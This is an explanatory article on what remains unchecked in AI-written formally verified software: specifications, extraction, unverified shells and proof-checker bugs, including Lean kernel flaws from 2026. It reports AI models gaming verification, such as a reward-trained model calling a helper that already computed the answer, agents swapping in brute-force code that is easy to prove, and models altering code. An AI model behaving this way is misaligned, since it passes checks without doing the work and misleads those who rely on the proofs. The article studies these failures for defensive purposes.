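# The trusted computing base of AI-written verified software: what stays unchecked after proof and extraction

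## What a proof about a program says, and what it takes for granted

Formal verification is the use of mathematical proof to establish that a program meets its specification, a formal statement of what the program must do. The proof covers every input within the range of the specification, whereas a passing test covers only the input that was tried. Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare laid the foundations in the late 1960s, but for decades verification took so much labour that few projects attempted it. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) describes more than thirty verified systems in use, including compilers, cryptographic libraries, air traffic control software and software for the Sizewell B nuclear power station.

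Proofs about programs are long and mostly tedious, so people make mistakes in them. Verification projects therefore write the proof in a formal language and run it through a proof checker, or kernel, which is a small program that contains the rules of one logic. The kernel takes a statement and a proposed proof, checks each step against those rules, and accepts or rejects the proof. A proof that it accepts is called machine-checked.

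People rarely write out those steps by hand. They use tactics, which are programs that search for a proof or build one, and increasingly they ask an AI model. Neither has to be reliable. Rocq Prover's *Introduction and Contents* explains that a buggy tactic cannot get an incorrect proof past the kernel of Rocq, one of the tools discussed below, and the same is true of a buggy language model.

The main tools are these:

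| Tool | What it is | What accepts the proof | How the code comes to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocq (formerly Coq) | A proof assistant: a language for stating theorems and proving them interactively | A small kernel | Translation to OCaml or Haskell |
| Lean | A proof assistant that is also a functional programming language | A small kernel | Lean's own compiler, by way of C |
| F\* | A programming language whose types can carry specifications | Mainly the solver Z3 | Translation to C, among others |
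| Dafny | A programming language with specifications written beside the code | The verifier Boogie and Z3 | Translation to C#, among others |
| Verus | A verifier for programs in Rust | Z3 | The ordinary Rust compiler |
| SPARK | A subset of the language Ada with specifications, long in use in aviation and defence | Automatic provers | An ordinary Ada compiler |

Z3 is an SMT solver, a program that tries to decide automatically whether a logical formula can be true. Solvers save a great deal of work, since the programmer writes down conditions and usually gets a verdict without writing a proof. But anyone who relies on the verdict must trust both the solver and the translation from program to formula, and each is much larger than a proof assistant's kernel.

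### A message decoder

A small invented example makes the rest easier to follow. A server receives messages over a network connection. The connection delivers a plain stream of bytes with nothing to show where one message stops, so the sender puts the length in front of each message, as a four-byte number with the most significant byte first. Write |m| for the number of bytes in a message m, len4(n) for the last 32 bits of the number n as four bytes, and ++ for joining two byte sequences. Then

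encode(m) = len4(|m|) ++ m

The message "hello" becomes nine bytes, in hexadecimal 00 00 00 05 68 65 6c 6c 6f. The function decode reverses this. It reads the first four bytes as a number n. If exactly n bytes follow, it returns "some" together with those bytes. Otherwise it returns "none". Both functions are pure, meaning that their output depends only on their input and they don't touch files, clocks or the network.

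The theorem about them is

∀ m. |m| < 2³² → decode(encode(m)) = some m

In words: for every message m shorter than 2³² bytes (about 4.3 billion), encoding m and then decoding the result gives back m, unchanged.

The proof uses read4, the function that turns four bytes back into a number. For any n below 2³², read4(len4(n)) = n, which is why the theorem limits the length of m. So decode reads the number |m| from the first four bytes of encode(m). The next |m| bytes are m itself, and decode returns them. The argument fails at |m| = 2³², because the last 32 bits of that number are all zero. Testing could not check every message, since there are about 1.1 trillion five-byte messages alone. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) gives a real theorem of the same form, also with a size limit, that an AI agent proved in Lean for the compression format zlib.

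So far the developers have only two mathematical definitions and a fact about them. To get a server, they need extraction, which translates a definition in a proof assistant into a program in an ordinary language such as OCaml or C. (Verus and SPARK skip this step because they analyse the same Rust or Ada text that the compiler compiles. Their users must instead trust the tool's model of the language.) The developers also need a shell, the unverified code that surrounds the proved part and performs effects. Here the shell is a loop that uses the operating system to read bytes from a socket (the program's end of the network connection), calls decode, and acts on the message. The functions encode and decode are the verified core, and the verification boundary lies between them and the loop.

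### Five conditions between the theorem and the server

The developers want to know that whenever a client sends m, the server acts on m. That is a claim about a process on a machine, with a stack, a memory allocator and a network card. The theorem's decode, however, is a mathematical function, and the proof checker never had the process as its input. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to Lean's kernel, explains that to believe a proved statement about a Lean program, one has to trust the logic and the kernel that checked the proof. Applying the statement to the compiled program also requires trust in the compiler.

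The trusted computing base (TCB) is everything whose failure could make the running program violate its specification, or make the specification miss its purpose, even though the checker accepted the proof. "Trusted" means only that the result depends on these parts, not that anyone has shown they deserve the trust. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) lists the specification, the verifier, the compiler, the build system, the libraries, the operating system and the hardware as parts of the TCB.

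Readers don't need to trust the proof itself, however long it is. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had AI agents write about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof about the machine code of the Signal messaging protocol. The result rests on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor semantics. A sceptical reader needs to read only those 26,000 lines, but still has to trust Lean's kernel and the hardware.

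The theorem about the decoder supports the claim about the server if five conditions all hold. Each is listed here with a way it can fail.

1. The specification captures the intent. Suppose encode and decode both put the least significant byte first. The theorem is still true, since each function undoes the other. But a client that follows the agreed format sends 00 00 00 05 in front of "hello", and the server reads that as 83,886,080.

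2. The proof is valid and rests only on acceptable axioms. An axiom is a statement that the checker accepts without proof. Suppose the author got tired of the length condition and added the axiom that read4(len4(n)) = n for every n whatever. The numbers 0 and 2³² have the same last 32 bits, so the axiom makes 0 equal to 2³². From a contradiction any statement follows, including the theorem for a decode that always returns "none".

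3. Extraction preserves meaning. Numbers in a proof assistant have no upper limit. Suppose the extracted program keeps the length in a signed 32-bit integer. A message of three billion bytes then has a length of −1,294,967,296, and the program rejects a message that the theorem covers.

4. The compiler and the runtime preserve it again. (The runtime is the support code, such as the memory allocator, that every compiled program in a language relies on.) Suppose a faulty optimisation leaves out the instruction that reads the first length byte. Messages under 16,777,216 bytes still arrive intact, so ordinary tests pass, and longer ones fail.

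5. The shell meets the conditions that the core relies on. The theorem is about decode applied to one whole encoded message. A read from a socket returns whatever has arrived, perhaps only 00 00 00 05 68 65. Those six bytes are not the encoding of any message, so the theorem does not apply to them; decode quite correctly returns "none", and the server throws away the start of a perfectly good "hello". A server with a verified core crashed on partial reads of this kind, as Fonseca and colleagues found.

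In each of these stories, the other four conditions hold but the claim about the server is false. The argument therefore needs all five conditions, and none follows from the others. Lean's reference manual separates the first two, distinguishing whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. If a condition fails, the program may still be correct, but the proof is no longer a reason to think so.

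Let p₁ to p₅ be the chances that conditions 1 to 5 fail. The chance that at least one fails is between the largest of these and their sum. Machine checking can make p₂ very low. But if there is a one in twenty chance that the specification misses the intent, the chance that at least one condition fails is at least one in twenty, however long the proof is.

Developers can change which links they depend on. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used AI agents to verify xv6, a small Unix-like operating system kernel. Their theorem is about the bytes of the compiled kernel, so it doesn't depend on the compiler being correct. It depends instead on the correctness of a formal model of the RISC-V processor, its memory and its devices. The standard processor model they started from contained a bug, which they found and fixed.

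The same project shows why a specification has to be read precisely. One of its theorems covers a user who types "echo hello world" at the console. Errors aside, the only output the system can then produce is "hello world". The theorem does not require any output, so a kernel that stayed silent forever would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich therefore point to running the system in an emulator and typing the command as a simple way to show that output does appear.

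The phrase "formally verified" alone hides all of this. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) wants to abolish the phrase "formally verified software" and have people name the properties they proved and the object they proved them about. Huang and colleagues similarly decline to call any system in their survey "bug-free". For the decoder, an accurate description would be that someone has proved the round trip for two Lean or Rocq definitions, on messages under 2³² bytes. This is the claim the checker checked, and it is much weaker than "a verified server".

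### Why the question has become pressing

For most of the subject's history, the second condition took the most work to meet. Huang and colleagues put the effort behind seL4, a verified operating system kernel of somewhat over 10,000 lines, at about 31 person-years. Kaashoek and Zeldovich went from an idea to a finished theorem about the xv6 kernel, which has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, in 102 days, and ended with 1.6 million lines of Rocq. The drop in labour is very large, although the two results are not equivalent. For example, the xv6 theorems do not cover leaks of information between processes.

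AI agents now produce more or less entire verified libraries. In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026), an agent wrote the internal specifications and every proof for a cryptographic library in Verus in 11.4 hours. People had already supplied the high-level contracts and the trusted library, so they were still partly responsible for the first condition. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), agents wrote the code as well as the proofs for a collection of security software in SPARK that runs without an operating system. Some defects remained after proof, including an encoder that was correct for only one of its parameter sets. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, August 2026) calls the combined task of writing code and proofs verified code generation, and found that agents still fell short of it on whole repositories.

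Making proofs easier to produce also removes an unplanned safeguard. Keles argues that when a proof took years, people could assume that the researchers had not proved something trivial, because their reputations depended on it and others reviewed the work and built on it. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the volume of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold, far beyond what the small research community can read. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) also see the bottleneck moving to specifications, models and assumptions.

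An agent's own report is poor evidence about any of those. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes agents that wrote checkers for the answers of automatic solvers, using Verus and the proof assistant Isabelle. Independent review and testing caught each of the faults it describes, after the checks of the agent that did the work had passed. One checker verified even though the code that printed its result, which corresponds to the decoder's shell, could print the wrong verdict.

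Meanwhile, the unproved parts have become easier to attack. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) starts by observing that AI can now easily find and exploit bugs in ordinary software, and a shell is ordinary software. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with code that breaks the implicit rules of its own design, which rarely causes the failures that automated tools detect. It compares four ways of using language models to look for such bugs, and the simplest worked best. The server that throws away half-arrived messages has this kind of bug, and because it keeps running, a tool that watches for crashes won't detect the problem.

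## The specification: correct proofs of the wrong statement

The condition about intent is the only one of the five that no proof could settle. A proof relates two formal objects, and what people want from a program isn't one until somebody writes it down. As Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization*, the user is the only authority on whether a specification is right.

A function's specification usually has two parts. The precondition P(x) describes the inputs x that the function must handle, and the postcondition Q(x, y) describes the outputs y that are acceptable for x. A program C is correct if Q(x, C(x)) holds for every x that satisfies P. In the decoder theorem, the precondition is |m| < 2³². Either part can be wrong, and the table gives an invented decoder example of each fault.

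| Failure | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Too weak | If decode(b) = some m, then m is shorter than b | A decode that always returns "none" meets it |
| Wrong | The number in front of a message counts its own four bytes as well as the message | The proof succeeds, and the server misreads every client that follows the agreed format |
| Contradictory | decode returns "none" for all inputs under five bytes, and the round trip holds for every message | The empty message encodes to four bytes, so no decode meets both statements |
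| Vacuous | If encode(m) is shorter than four bytes, then decode(encode(m)) = some m | No encoded message is that short, so every decode meets it |
| Silent on a property | The round trip, with no limit on running time | A decode that tries every message until one encodes to its input meets it, after up to about 1.1 trillion attempts for "hello" |

Somebody eventually notices contradictory postconditions, because nobody can finish the proof. Contradictory preconditions make the proof trivial, since any conclusion follows from a contradiction, and the checker accepts it. The checker can also accept proofs of specifications that are weak, wrong or omit something important.

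### What the round trip leaves open

Here are two functions that do nothing:

encode(m) = m, decode(b) = some b

They satisfy decode(encode(m)) = some m for every message m, with no length limit. A developer who asks an agent for a verified file format and checks only that it proved the round trip could get these functions.

The theorem implies that encode never turns two different messages into the same bytes, because if encode(m) = encode(m′), decoding both sides gives m = m′. But it doesn't determine which bytes encode writes, or what decode does with bytes that encode never writes, which are the bytes an attacker on a network will send.

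The obvious remedy is to add the converse:

∀ b, m. decode(b) = some m → encode(m) = b

Now decode can't accept anything that encode wouldn't have written. Unfortunately the two do-nothing functions satisfy this too, and there is a general reason. Let π be any reversible relabelling of byte sequences, and define

encode′(m) = π(encode(m)), decode′(b) = decode(π⁻¹(b))

Then decode′(encode′(m)) = decode(π⁻¹(π(encode(m)))) = decode(encode(m)) = some m, and the converse follows in the same way. So if one format satisfies the two theorems, all its scrambled versions do. Statements in which bytes appear only as one function's output and the other's input therefore cannot specify a particular format.

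The specification therefore has to describe the bytes themselves, as the definition of len4 does for the length field. For all b and m, the requirement on decode is

decode(b) = some m ⟺ |m| < 2³² and b = len4(|m|) ++ m

This determines what decode returns on every input. For a given b, at most one m can satisfy the right-hand side, namely b without its first four bytes. If that m satisfies it, decode must return m, and otherwise it must return "none". For encode, the developers require encode(m) = len4(|m|) ++ m below the limit. They also have to decide what encode does above the limit, where refusing the message would be sensible. The round trip then follows.

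Many real formats allow several encodings of the same content. Two compression programs can write different files from one document, both of them legal. In that case somebody has to define a relation Valid(b, m), meaning "b is a legal encoding of m", and should take it from the published standard and not from the code. Three theorems then do the work:

- Valid(encode(m), m): the encoder writes only legal files.
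- Valid(b, m) → decode(b) = some m: the decoder reads every legal file, including files from other people's encoders.
- decode(b) = some m → Valid(b, m): the decoder rejects everything else.

Even this may not be enough for a compressor, since a format may allow uncompressed storage, and a program that never compresses anything would then pass. No one can prove that the output is always shorter than the input, because there are fewer short byte sequences than long ones, so a lossless compressor must leave some inputs at least as long as they were. A specification can limit how much a file grows, but how well the program compresses typical files has to be measured.

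Training can lead a model to exploit gaps like these without anyone intending it. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a model whose reward depended on the verifier's verdict. Its outputs soon became short and repetitive, and some satisfied postconditions that barely constrained the task. In one exercise, the specification contained a helper function that already computed the answer, and the model's code called it. The verifier's verdicts were correct, since the code met the specification.

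### Thirty-eight defects that reviewers missed

The Vero benchmark gives the best evidence on how carefully written specifications go wrong, because Ye and colleagues included a way to prove that a specification is defective. They translated 43 software repositories into Lean, 13 from the verification languages Dafny, Verus and Coq and 30 from Python. The benchmark has 743 functions and 2,705 specifications, and people reviewed every translated definition and specification. Agents either receive the code and write only the proofs, or write both. The grader inserts the parts that agents may edit into a fresh copy of the repository, so an agent can't pass by weakening a specification.

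Each repository has a type called RepoImpl, with one slot for every function that the repository must provide. An implementation is one way of filling all the slots, and a specification S is a statement about an arbitrary implementation. For a small bank, for instance, one specification requires that a newly created account has a balance of zero. Since S isn't tied to particular code, Lean can also express the claim that no code whatever satisfies it. Write 𝒮 for the set of specifications of a repository and "canonical" for the reference implementation. The audit accepts a machine-checked proof of any of these:

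1. ¬ ⋀_{S ∈ 𝒮} S(canonical). The reference code violates at least one specification.
2. ¬ ∃ impl. S(impl), for some S in 𝒮. No program can satisfy S.
3. (∀ S ∈ 𝒮′. ∃ impl. S(impl)) ∧ ¬ ∃ impl. ⋀_{S ∈ 𝒮′} S(impl), for some 𝒮′ ⊆ 𝒮. Programs can satisfy each specification in the group separately, but no program satisfies all of them.

Two AI agents searched for such proofs while the benchmark was under construction, and people reviewed every finding. The agents' findings mostly overlapped. The reviewers confirmed 38 defective specifications, 1.4 percent of the total, in 9 of the 43 repositories, and all were repaired before the published evaluation. Eighteen mistranslated a definition or its meaning, 16 of them in a single repository for Huffman coding. Another 17 lacked a necessary condition, two didn't match the reference code, and one directly conflicted with another specification.

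The conflict concerned Base64, a way of writing binary data with 64 printable characters, with "=" as padding at the end. The function charToBits looks up one character. One specification required it to return "some none", meaning a legal character that carries no data, for "=" (0x3D). Another required plain "none", meaning an illegal character, for everything outside the alphabet, including all codes between "9" (0x39) and "A" (0x41). But "=" falls in that range, so the function would have to return two different values for the same character. Each specification looks sensible alone, and a reviewer who reads them one at a time will probably approve both. The fix exempted "=" from the second specification.

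Most of the missing conditions are ones that people leave unsaid. Three specifications about sorted keys were meant to hold "for every comparison function", and an agent refuted them with a function that gives the same answer for all keys. Another three stated that combining two bit masks preserves the length of the first, which is false if the second is shorter. Four more compared counts of set bits with a limit in 64-bit arithmetic, and failed for masks so long that the count overflows. The first attempt to repair those four was also unsound, and an auditing agent rejected it. Ye and colleagues later proved that the reference code satisfies the repaired bit-mask specifications, which is much stronger evidence for the repairs than the fact that the old counterexamples no longer work.

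The cryptographic library libcrux also had wrong specifications, as a later section describes, so the problem is not limited to benchmarks. The audit can only detect specifications that the reference code violates or that are impossible to meet. A specification that is too weak has neither fault, so none of the three formulas can detect it.

### Properties that nobody wrote down

One of the Vero repositories comes from a Python library that uses the Hungarian algorithm to solve the assignment problem, which is to match n workers to n jobs at the lowest total cost, given the cost of each worker doing each job. The Lean version is a 409-line state machine, and proving that its answer is optimal requires an invariant that links its internal state to optimality at every step. With the code held fixed, every agent configuration proved the same 12 of 19 specifications. The other seven were the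 claims about optimality and bounds on the total cost.

When the agents could choose their own code, three of the four configurations replaced the Hungarian algorithm with a 164-line program that lists every possible assignment and keeps the cheapest, and they proved all 19 specifications. The program always gives a right answer, but it has to check n! assignments. For 20 workers that is about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, which would take about 77 years at a billion assignments per second. Ye and colleagues describe the program as unusable in production but don't count the substitution as cheating. That seems fair, because the specifications required only the cheapest assignment. The incentive is still worrying, because an agent that has to write both code and proof will do better with whatever code is easiest to verify.

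No specification of the same form could have excluded the slow program. In Lean's logic, two functions that return equal outputs for all inputs are equal, so whatever is true of a fast function is also true of a slow one that returns the same outputs. To prove a time limit, developers make the function return a count of its steps along with its result, and then prove a bound on the count, such as c·n³ for some constant c. They must then trust that the counted steps correspond to real work. Alternatively, they can time the program on large inputs, which takes less work and would have exposed the problem at once in this case.

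Slow code is common enough to matter. In *AuxSpec*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had AI models write Lean specifications and programs for 3,037 programming exercises. Of the programs that passed all their tests, an AI judge rejected 19.6 percent as likely to run too long or never stop.

A specification can also depend on a word whose meaning seems obvious, such as "length". The function leftpad adds padding to the left of a string until it reaches a given length n. In *Let's Prove Leftpad*, Hillel Wayne specified it in three clauses: the length of the output is max(n, length of the string), the output begins with nothing but padding, and it ends with the original string. Wayne collected 22 proofs in 20 verification systems. Luke Plant, a programmer, later ran some of the proved programs on awkward text, which apparently nobody had done before. The table shows how many padding characters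 they added when n was 10.

| Input | Expected | Java | Haskell and Lean | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A treble clef sign | 9 | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| "résumé", each é stored as one code point | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| "résumé", each é stored as e plus an accent | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| A Hebrew letter with three marks | 9 | 6 | 6 | 2 |

All of these programs satisfy the three clauses, but they measure length differently. Haskell and Lean count code points, which are entries in Unicode, the standard catalogue of characters and marks. Java counts 16-bit units, so the treble clef counts as two. The Rust version counted bytes because of how Plant passed the text in, and he concedes that another choice would have made it match Haskell and Lean. The Lean theorem holds for lists of any kind of element, not text specifically, and whoever calls the function decides what an element is.

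Plant also tried an unproved Swift version written by ChatGPT. It gave the expected output for all six of his inputs because Swift happens to count what a reader would call a character. Plant admits that the expected outputs are debatable, since they assume that people use leftpad to line up text on a screen. Wayne replied that the proved properties didn't match what was needed. He contrasted this with proofs whose assumptions fail in practice, such as the assumption that a string of 10³⁰⁰ characters fits in memory.

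### How often AI-written specifications are right

Researchers usually score a specification on two properties, soundness and completeness. By Lahiri's definitions, a specification is sound if it accepts correct behaviour and complete if it rejects incorrect behaviour. (Soundness of a proof checker is a different property.) If each test has an input i and a correct output o, the specification is sound on the tests if it accepts every pair (i, o). To measure completeness, the researcher changes each o into a wrong output o′ and counts how many of the wrong pairs the specification rejects. A postcondition that is always true is sound but has a completeness of zero.

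People do not reliably judge whether a specification is complete. Lahiri describes a Dafny specification, written by GPT-4, for a function that finds the common elements of two arrays. It requires every element of the result to occur in both arrays, and forbids duplicates. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", even though an empty result always satisfies it.

Published success rates for AI-written specifications run from under 30 to about 90 percent, and much of the spread comes from how researchers scored the specifications. At the low end, *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked six models to write Rocq specifications for 164 small programming problems. A specification passed only if an AI prover could prove that it held for the input and output of every test, with an average of about 756 tests per problem. It also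 failed if the prover could show that it accepted any of ten wrong outputs. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, succeeded on 28 percent of the problems.

As a control, Yang and colleagues ran the same prover on specifications that experts had written and cross-reviewed, and only 30.5 percent of those passed the positive tests. With a ceiling of about 30 percent, a score of 28 percent reflects the prover's limits more than the quality of the specifications.

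Wang, Yuan and colleagues avoided relying on the prover to test postconditions by requiring two versions of each one. The first states what a correct output is and may quantify over infinitely many values, so it can't be run. The second is a program that returns true or false, which ordinary tests can run. A theorem states that the two agree on valid inputs. They trained an open model with 27 billion parameters, using test results and the verdicts of AI judges as a reward. Its success rate within four attempts rose from 14.3 to 84.3 percent on 300 held-out problems, and reached 90.5 percent on Verina, an older benchmark. These figures, from November 2026, are the most recent and are far above the earlier ones.

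These figures still measure only success at passing tests and judges. The 300 reference problems had also passed both, but experts who read them found errors in 21. An attempt to prove the programs correct exposed an error in one more, bringing the total to 22, or about 7 percent. In nine of the problems, both versions of the postcondition contained the same misunderstanding, so proving that the versions agreed did not reveal it.

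Verifier acceptance alone is a much worse guide. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,936 verifier-accepted specifications of Java methods, most of them from models older than those above. Of these, 22.7 percent had no postcondition at all, and in another 5.6 percent the model had altered the code. Only 35.6 percent both held on most valid runs and rejected most wrong outputs. The weakness is usually incompleteness. In *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026), an older open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, scored 0.63 for the correctness of the assertions it inserted into programs and 0.26 for their completeness.

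All these studies either start from correct code or leave the code out. In practice, people verify code because they don't know whether it is correct. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, therefore gave three models a requirement in English and a C program, without saying when the program was wrong. Of the 1,403 programs in their benchmark, 903 are wrong. A faithful specification must make verification of a wrong program fail for the right reason. The researchers tested this by turning each specification into runtime checks and running up to 40 tests to see whether the checks stopped the faulty runs and let the good ones pass. Each model wrote faithful specifications for only about a quarter of the wrong programs.

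This number is probably too low. The models ran with their reasoning mode switched off, and the automatic procedure could not classify 303 of GPT-5.5's 727 well-formed specifications. When people examined 50 of that model's specifications by hand, they judged 15 to be correct, where the procedure had found seven. Whatever the exact rate, the verifier accepted a wrong program in 33 cases because it satisfied GPT-5.5's specification, and in 27 of those the specification described the bug as the intended behaviour. For the correct programs, the models produced verifiable specifications more often when they saw only the code (22.7 percent) than when they also saw the requirement (18.5 percent). A team that selects specifications by whether they verify therefore favours ones that paraphrase the code.

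### Ways of testing a specification

**Satisfiability and vacuity checks.** A proof that some program meets all the specifications also shows that they are jointly satisfiable, but it doesn't rule out vacuity. The simplest check for vacuity is to prove that some input satisfies the precondition, ∃ x. P(x), preferably with an ordinary input as the witness. In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) constructed a specification that would get full marks if only its postcondition were scored, because the postcondition accepted every correct output and rejected every wrong one. But its precondition accepted none of the inputs that the program had to handle.

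Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, automated a subtler check. They replace a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless symbol and rerun the old proof. If Lean still accepts it, the proof never used the conclusion, probably because the hypotheses contradict each other. They work on mathematics, but the method carries over to programs. The check caught a theorem about the zeros of the Fresnel integral, a function from optics. The reference text lists the zeros in one quadrant of the plane by increasing absolute value. The Lean version assumed that their real parts increase. This is impossible because the quadrant contains zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to zero, so the list can't have a first member. The theorem had a valid proof, and every AI judge in the comparison had passed it.

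The check needs a finished proof and raises false alarms. On one dataset, 10 of its 23 flags were mistaken. It also can't detect a precondition that is merely too narrow. For example, a decoder theorem restricted to messages under 100 bytes has little use, but the check can't catch the problem because the theorem isn't vacuous.

**Mutating the code** tests a specification by introducing small faults into the program and trying to verify each faulty version. If a faulty version still verifies, the specification is probably too weak. The share of faulty versions that fail verification is a rough score, as Misu and colleagues show with a Java method that swaps the case of letters. The specification under test allowed "a" to become any capital letter and excluded valid inputs such as "+". It scored 36 percent on 33 mutants. An empty specification scored 9 percent, because the verifier couldn't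 prove an unrelated range check in some of the mutated code. An exact postcondition scored 94 percent, the maximum possible, because two mutants behave just like the original.

Misu and colleagues prefer to mutate inputs and outputs rather than code, and they score the precondition and postcondition separately so that a low score shows which one needs repair. Their verdict on whether a specification was adequate matched human raters' in 67 of 100 cases. A more serious flaw of mutating the code is that a specification that describes a bug as intended behaviour gets an excellent score, because it rejects every change to that behaviour, including the fix.

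Adding one concrete example to the decoder's specification, encode("hello") = 00 00 00 05 68 65 6c 6c 6f, rules out the do-nothing functions and the version that reverses the length bytes. It doesn't rule out an encoder that fills in only the last length byte, which fails on messages of 256 bytes or more, so the examples also need to include messages that long.

Users can also judge examples without reading logic. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a system that generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user which output is right. For example, it might ask whether the common elements of [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should be [2] or [2, 2]. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code they evaluated correctly rose from 40 to 84 percent. The method can't help with inputs that nobody thought of, or when the user's own expectation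 is wrong.

Mei and Douglas have one model translate the Lean statement back into English without access to the comments, and another compare the translation with the original text. Separating the two jobs makes a model less likely to explain away a discrepancy. But even an accurate translation can leave the problem hidden, as it did with the Fresnel zeros, where the English version repeated the mutually contradictory hypotheses.

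**Panels of AI reviewers.** Mei and Douglas also measured how often statements accepted by a reviewer were wrong. With GPT-5.5 as a single judge, the rate was 15.7, 4.4 and 14.8 percent on three datasets. With Claude Opus 4.6, it was 31.0, 9.2 and 21.4 percent. Both did worse when they judged 16 statements in one call. Combining direct judging, back-translation, numerical checks and vacuity checks lowered the rate to 4.8, 1.9 and 9.2 percent, but it also raised many false alarms, flagging 45, 38 and 15 percent of the statements labelled correct.

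Adding more judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. If three judges each missed one defect in ten, independently, all three would miss only one in a thousand. But language models tend to overlook the same things, and every judge accepted the Fresnel theorem. In the AuxSpec project, 31 faulty statements passed both the tests and the judges, and were found only when someone tried to prove that the two versions of each postcondition agree.

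**Comparison with a published standard.** Of the methods listed, only this one uses information from outside the project. Mei and Douglas translate a Lean formula into calls to an established numerical library, pick points in its domain, and compare the two sides. On one dataset, the comparison flagged 41 statements that were labelled correct, and all 41 had real defects. According to one of them, for a suitable function f, a single constant C bounds a certain error by C|z|^(m+1) for all m and all |z| ≤ 1. For f(z) = eᶻ and m = 1 the error is |z|, so C would have to be at least 1/|z|, which grows without bound as z approaches zero. The AI judges had approved the statement because it faithfully translated an English sentence that was itself false.

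For a file format, the equivalent is to run the specification on the examples published with the standard and on files from independent programs. Sampling can miss a single bad point or a domain that is too narrow, and a mistake in the binding between Lean and the reference library produces false alarms, as happened four times on another dataset. Standards also contain misprints. Most software has no published standard, so its developers have to rely on examples and on asking the people who will use it.

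## The proof checker and the assumptions it accepts

Suppose the developers are satisfied with their decoder's specification, and an AI agent sends them a million-line proof. Nobody will read it, but the developers can still rely on it if a sound checker accepts it and it doesn't assume what it was meant to prove.

### Checking a proof without trusting its author

In Lean and Rocq, a proof is an expression in a typed programming language, and the statement it proves is the expression's type. A proof that A implies B is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of each. To prove that "A and B" implies "B and A", the author writes a function that takes a pair (a, b) and returns (b, a). The kernel computes the types. Since a proves A and b proves B, (b, a) proves "B and A". If the function returned (a, b) instead, its type would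 not match the statement and the kernel would reject the proof. A long proof consists of many such steps.

Whether a proof is accepted depends only on the proof expression, the kernel and any axioms, so a sound kernel rejects a wrong proof even if a buggy tactic or language model produced it.

Kernels also have harder tasks than matching up pairs. A kernel must check whether two expressions are equal after computation, so that a proof of 4 = 4 also counts as a proof of 2 + 2 = 4. When an author declares a new data type, such as a list or a tree, the kernel must check the declaration and generate an induction rule for it. Several of the flaws described below were in how kernels performed one of these two tasks.

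Users can extend Lean with metaprograms, which are programs, such as tactics, that run while Lean processes a file. Anyone who builds a stranger's Lean project therefore runs the stranger's code in the same process as the kernel, before the kernel has checked anything. To get the full benefit of a small kernel, the recipient has to export the finished proof and check it in a separate process.

Dafny, Verus and F\* work differently. For a program C with precondition P and postcondition Q, the tool builds a formula and asks Z3 whether

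P(x) ∧ ¬Q(x, C(x))

can be true for any x. If Z3 answers that it can't, no valid input leads to a bad output, and the tool accepts the program. If Z3 finds such an x or gives up, the tool reports an error. The author's annotations are mostly hints that Z3 has to confirm in the same way, so these tools can also accept work from an untrusted author. But the user normally gets only a verdict, with no proof that a second, smaller program could recheck. A mistake in the translation or in Z3 can therefore produce the same "0 errors" as a correct program.

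The verdict can also change with the tool's version. *TLA-Verus* (Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a single release of Verus throughout its evaluation of AI models. A later release rejected every task in the paper's collection because the accepted syntax had changed.

### Two false proofs in July 2026

People usually discover a soundness bug by finding a proof of False, Lean's name for a contradiction. Such bugs are not new, and *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on the logician Lawrence Paulson's blog Machine Logic, mentions that people have found them in Isabelle and many other proof assistants. In 2026, however, AI models became good at finding these bugs.

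Patrick Hulin found a bug in Lean's kernel with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The kernel did not check one kind of definition for undefined variables. According to the release notes for the fixed version, *Lean 4.32.1* (Lean Language Reference, 2026), dated 22 July, a malicious metaprogram could use the bug to get a proof of False accepted, but only if it ran in the same process as the kernel. A program in that position already has cruder ways to make Lean accept bad proofs, so the bug gave attackers little new ability. It did not affect people who used comparator, Lean's recommended tool for checking proofs from untrusted authors.

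The next bug was more serious. The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. It has been open for nearly a century. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" produced with AI assistance. It contained no gaps, and Lean accepted it.

The exploit relied on a flaw in how Lean's kernel handled nested inductive types, which contain themselves inside another type, as when each node of a tree holds a list of trees. The kernel replaces the inner part with an auxiliary type it generates. It discarded any argument that the auxiliary type didn't mention without type-checking it, so it could miss an ill-typed expression there. Lean's front end does check those arguments, so ordinary source code could not trigger the bug. Forging a proof required a metaprogram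 that sent the declaration straight to the kernel.

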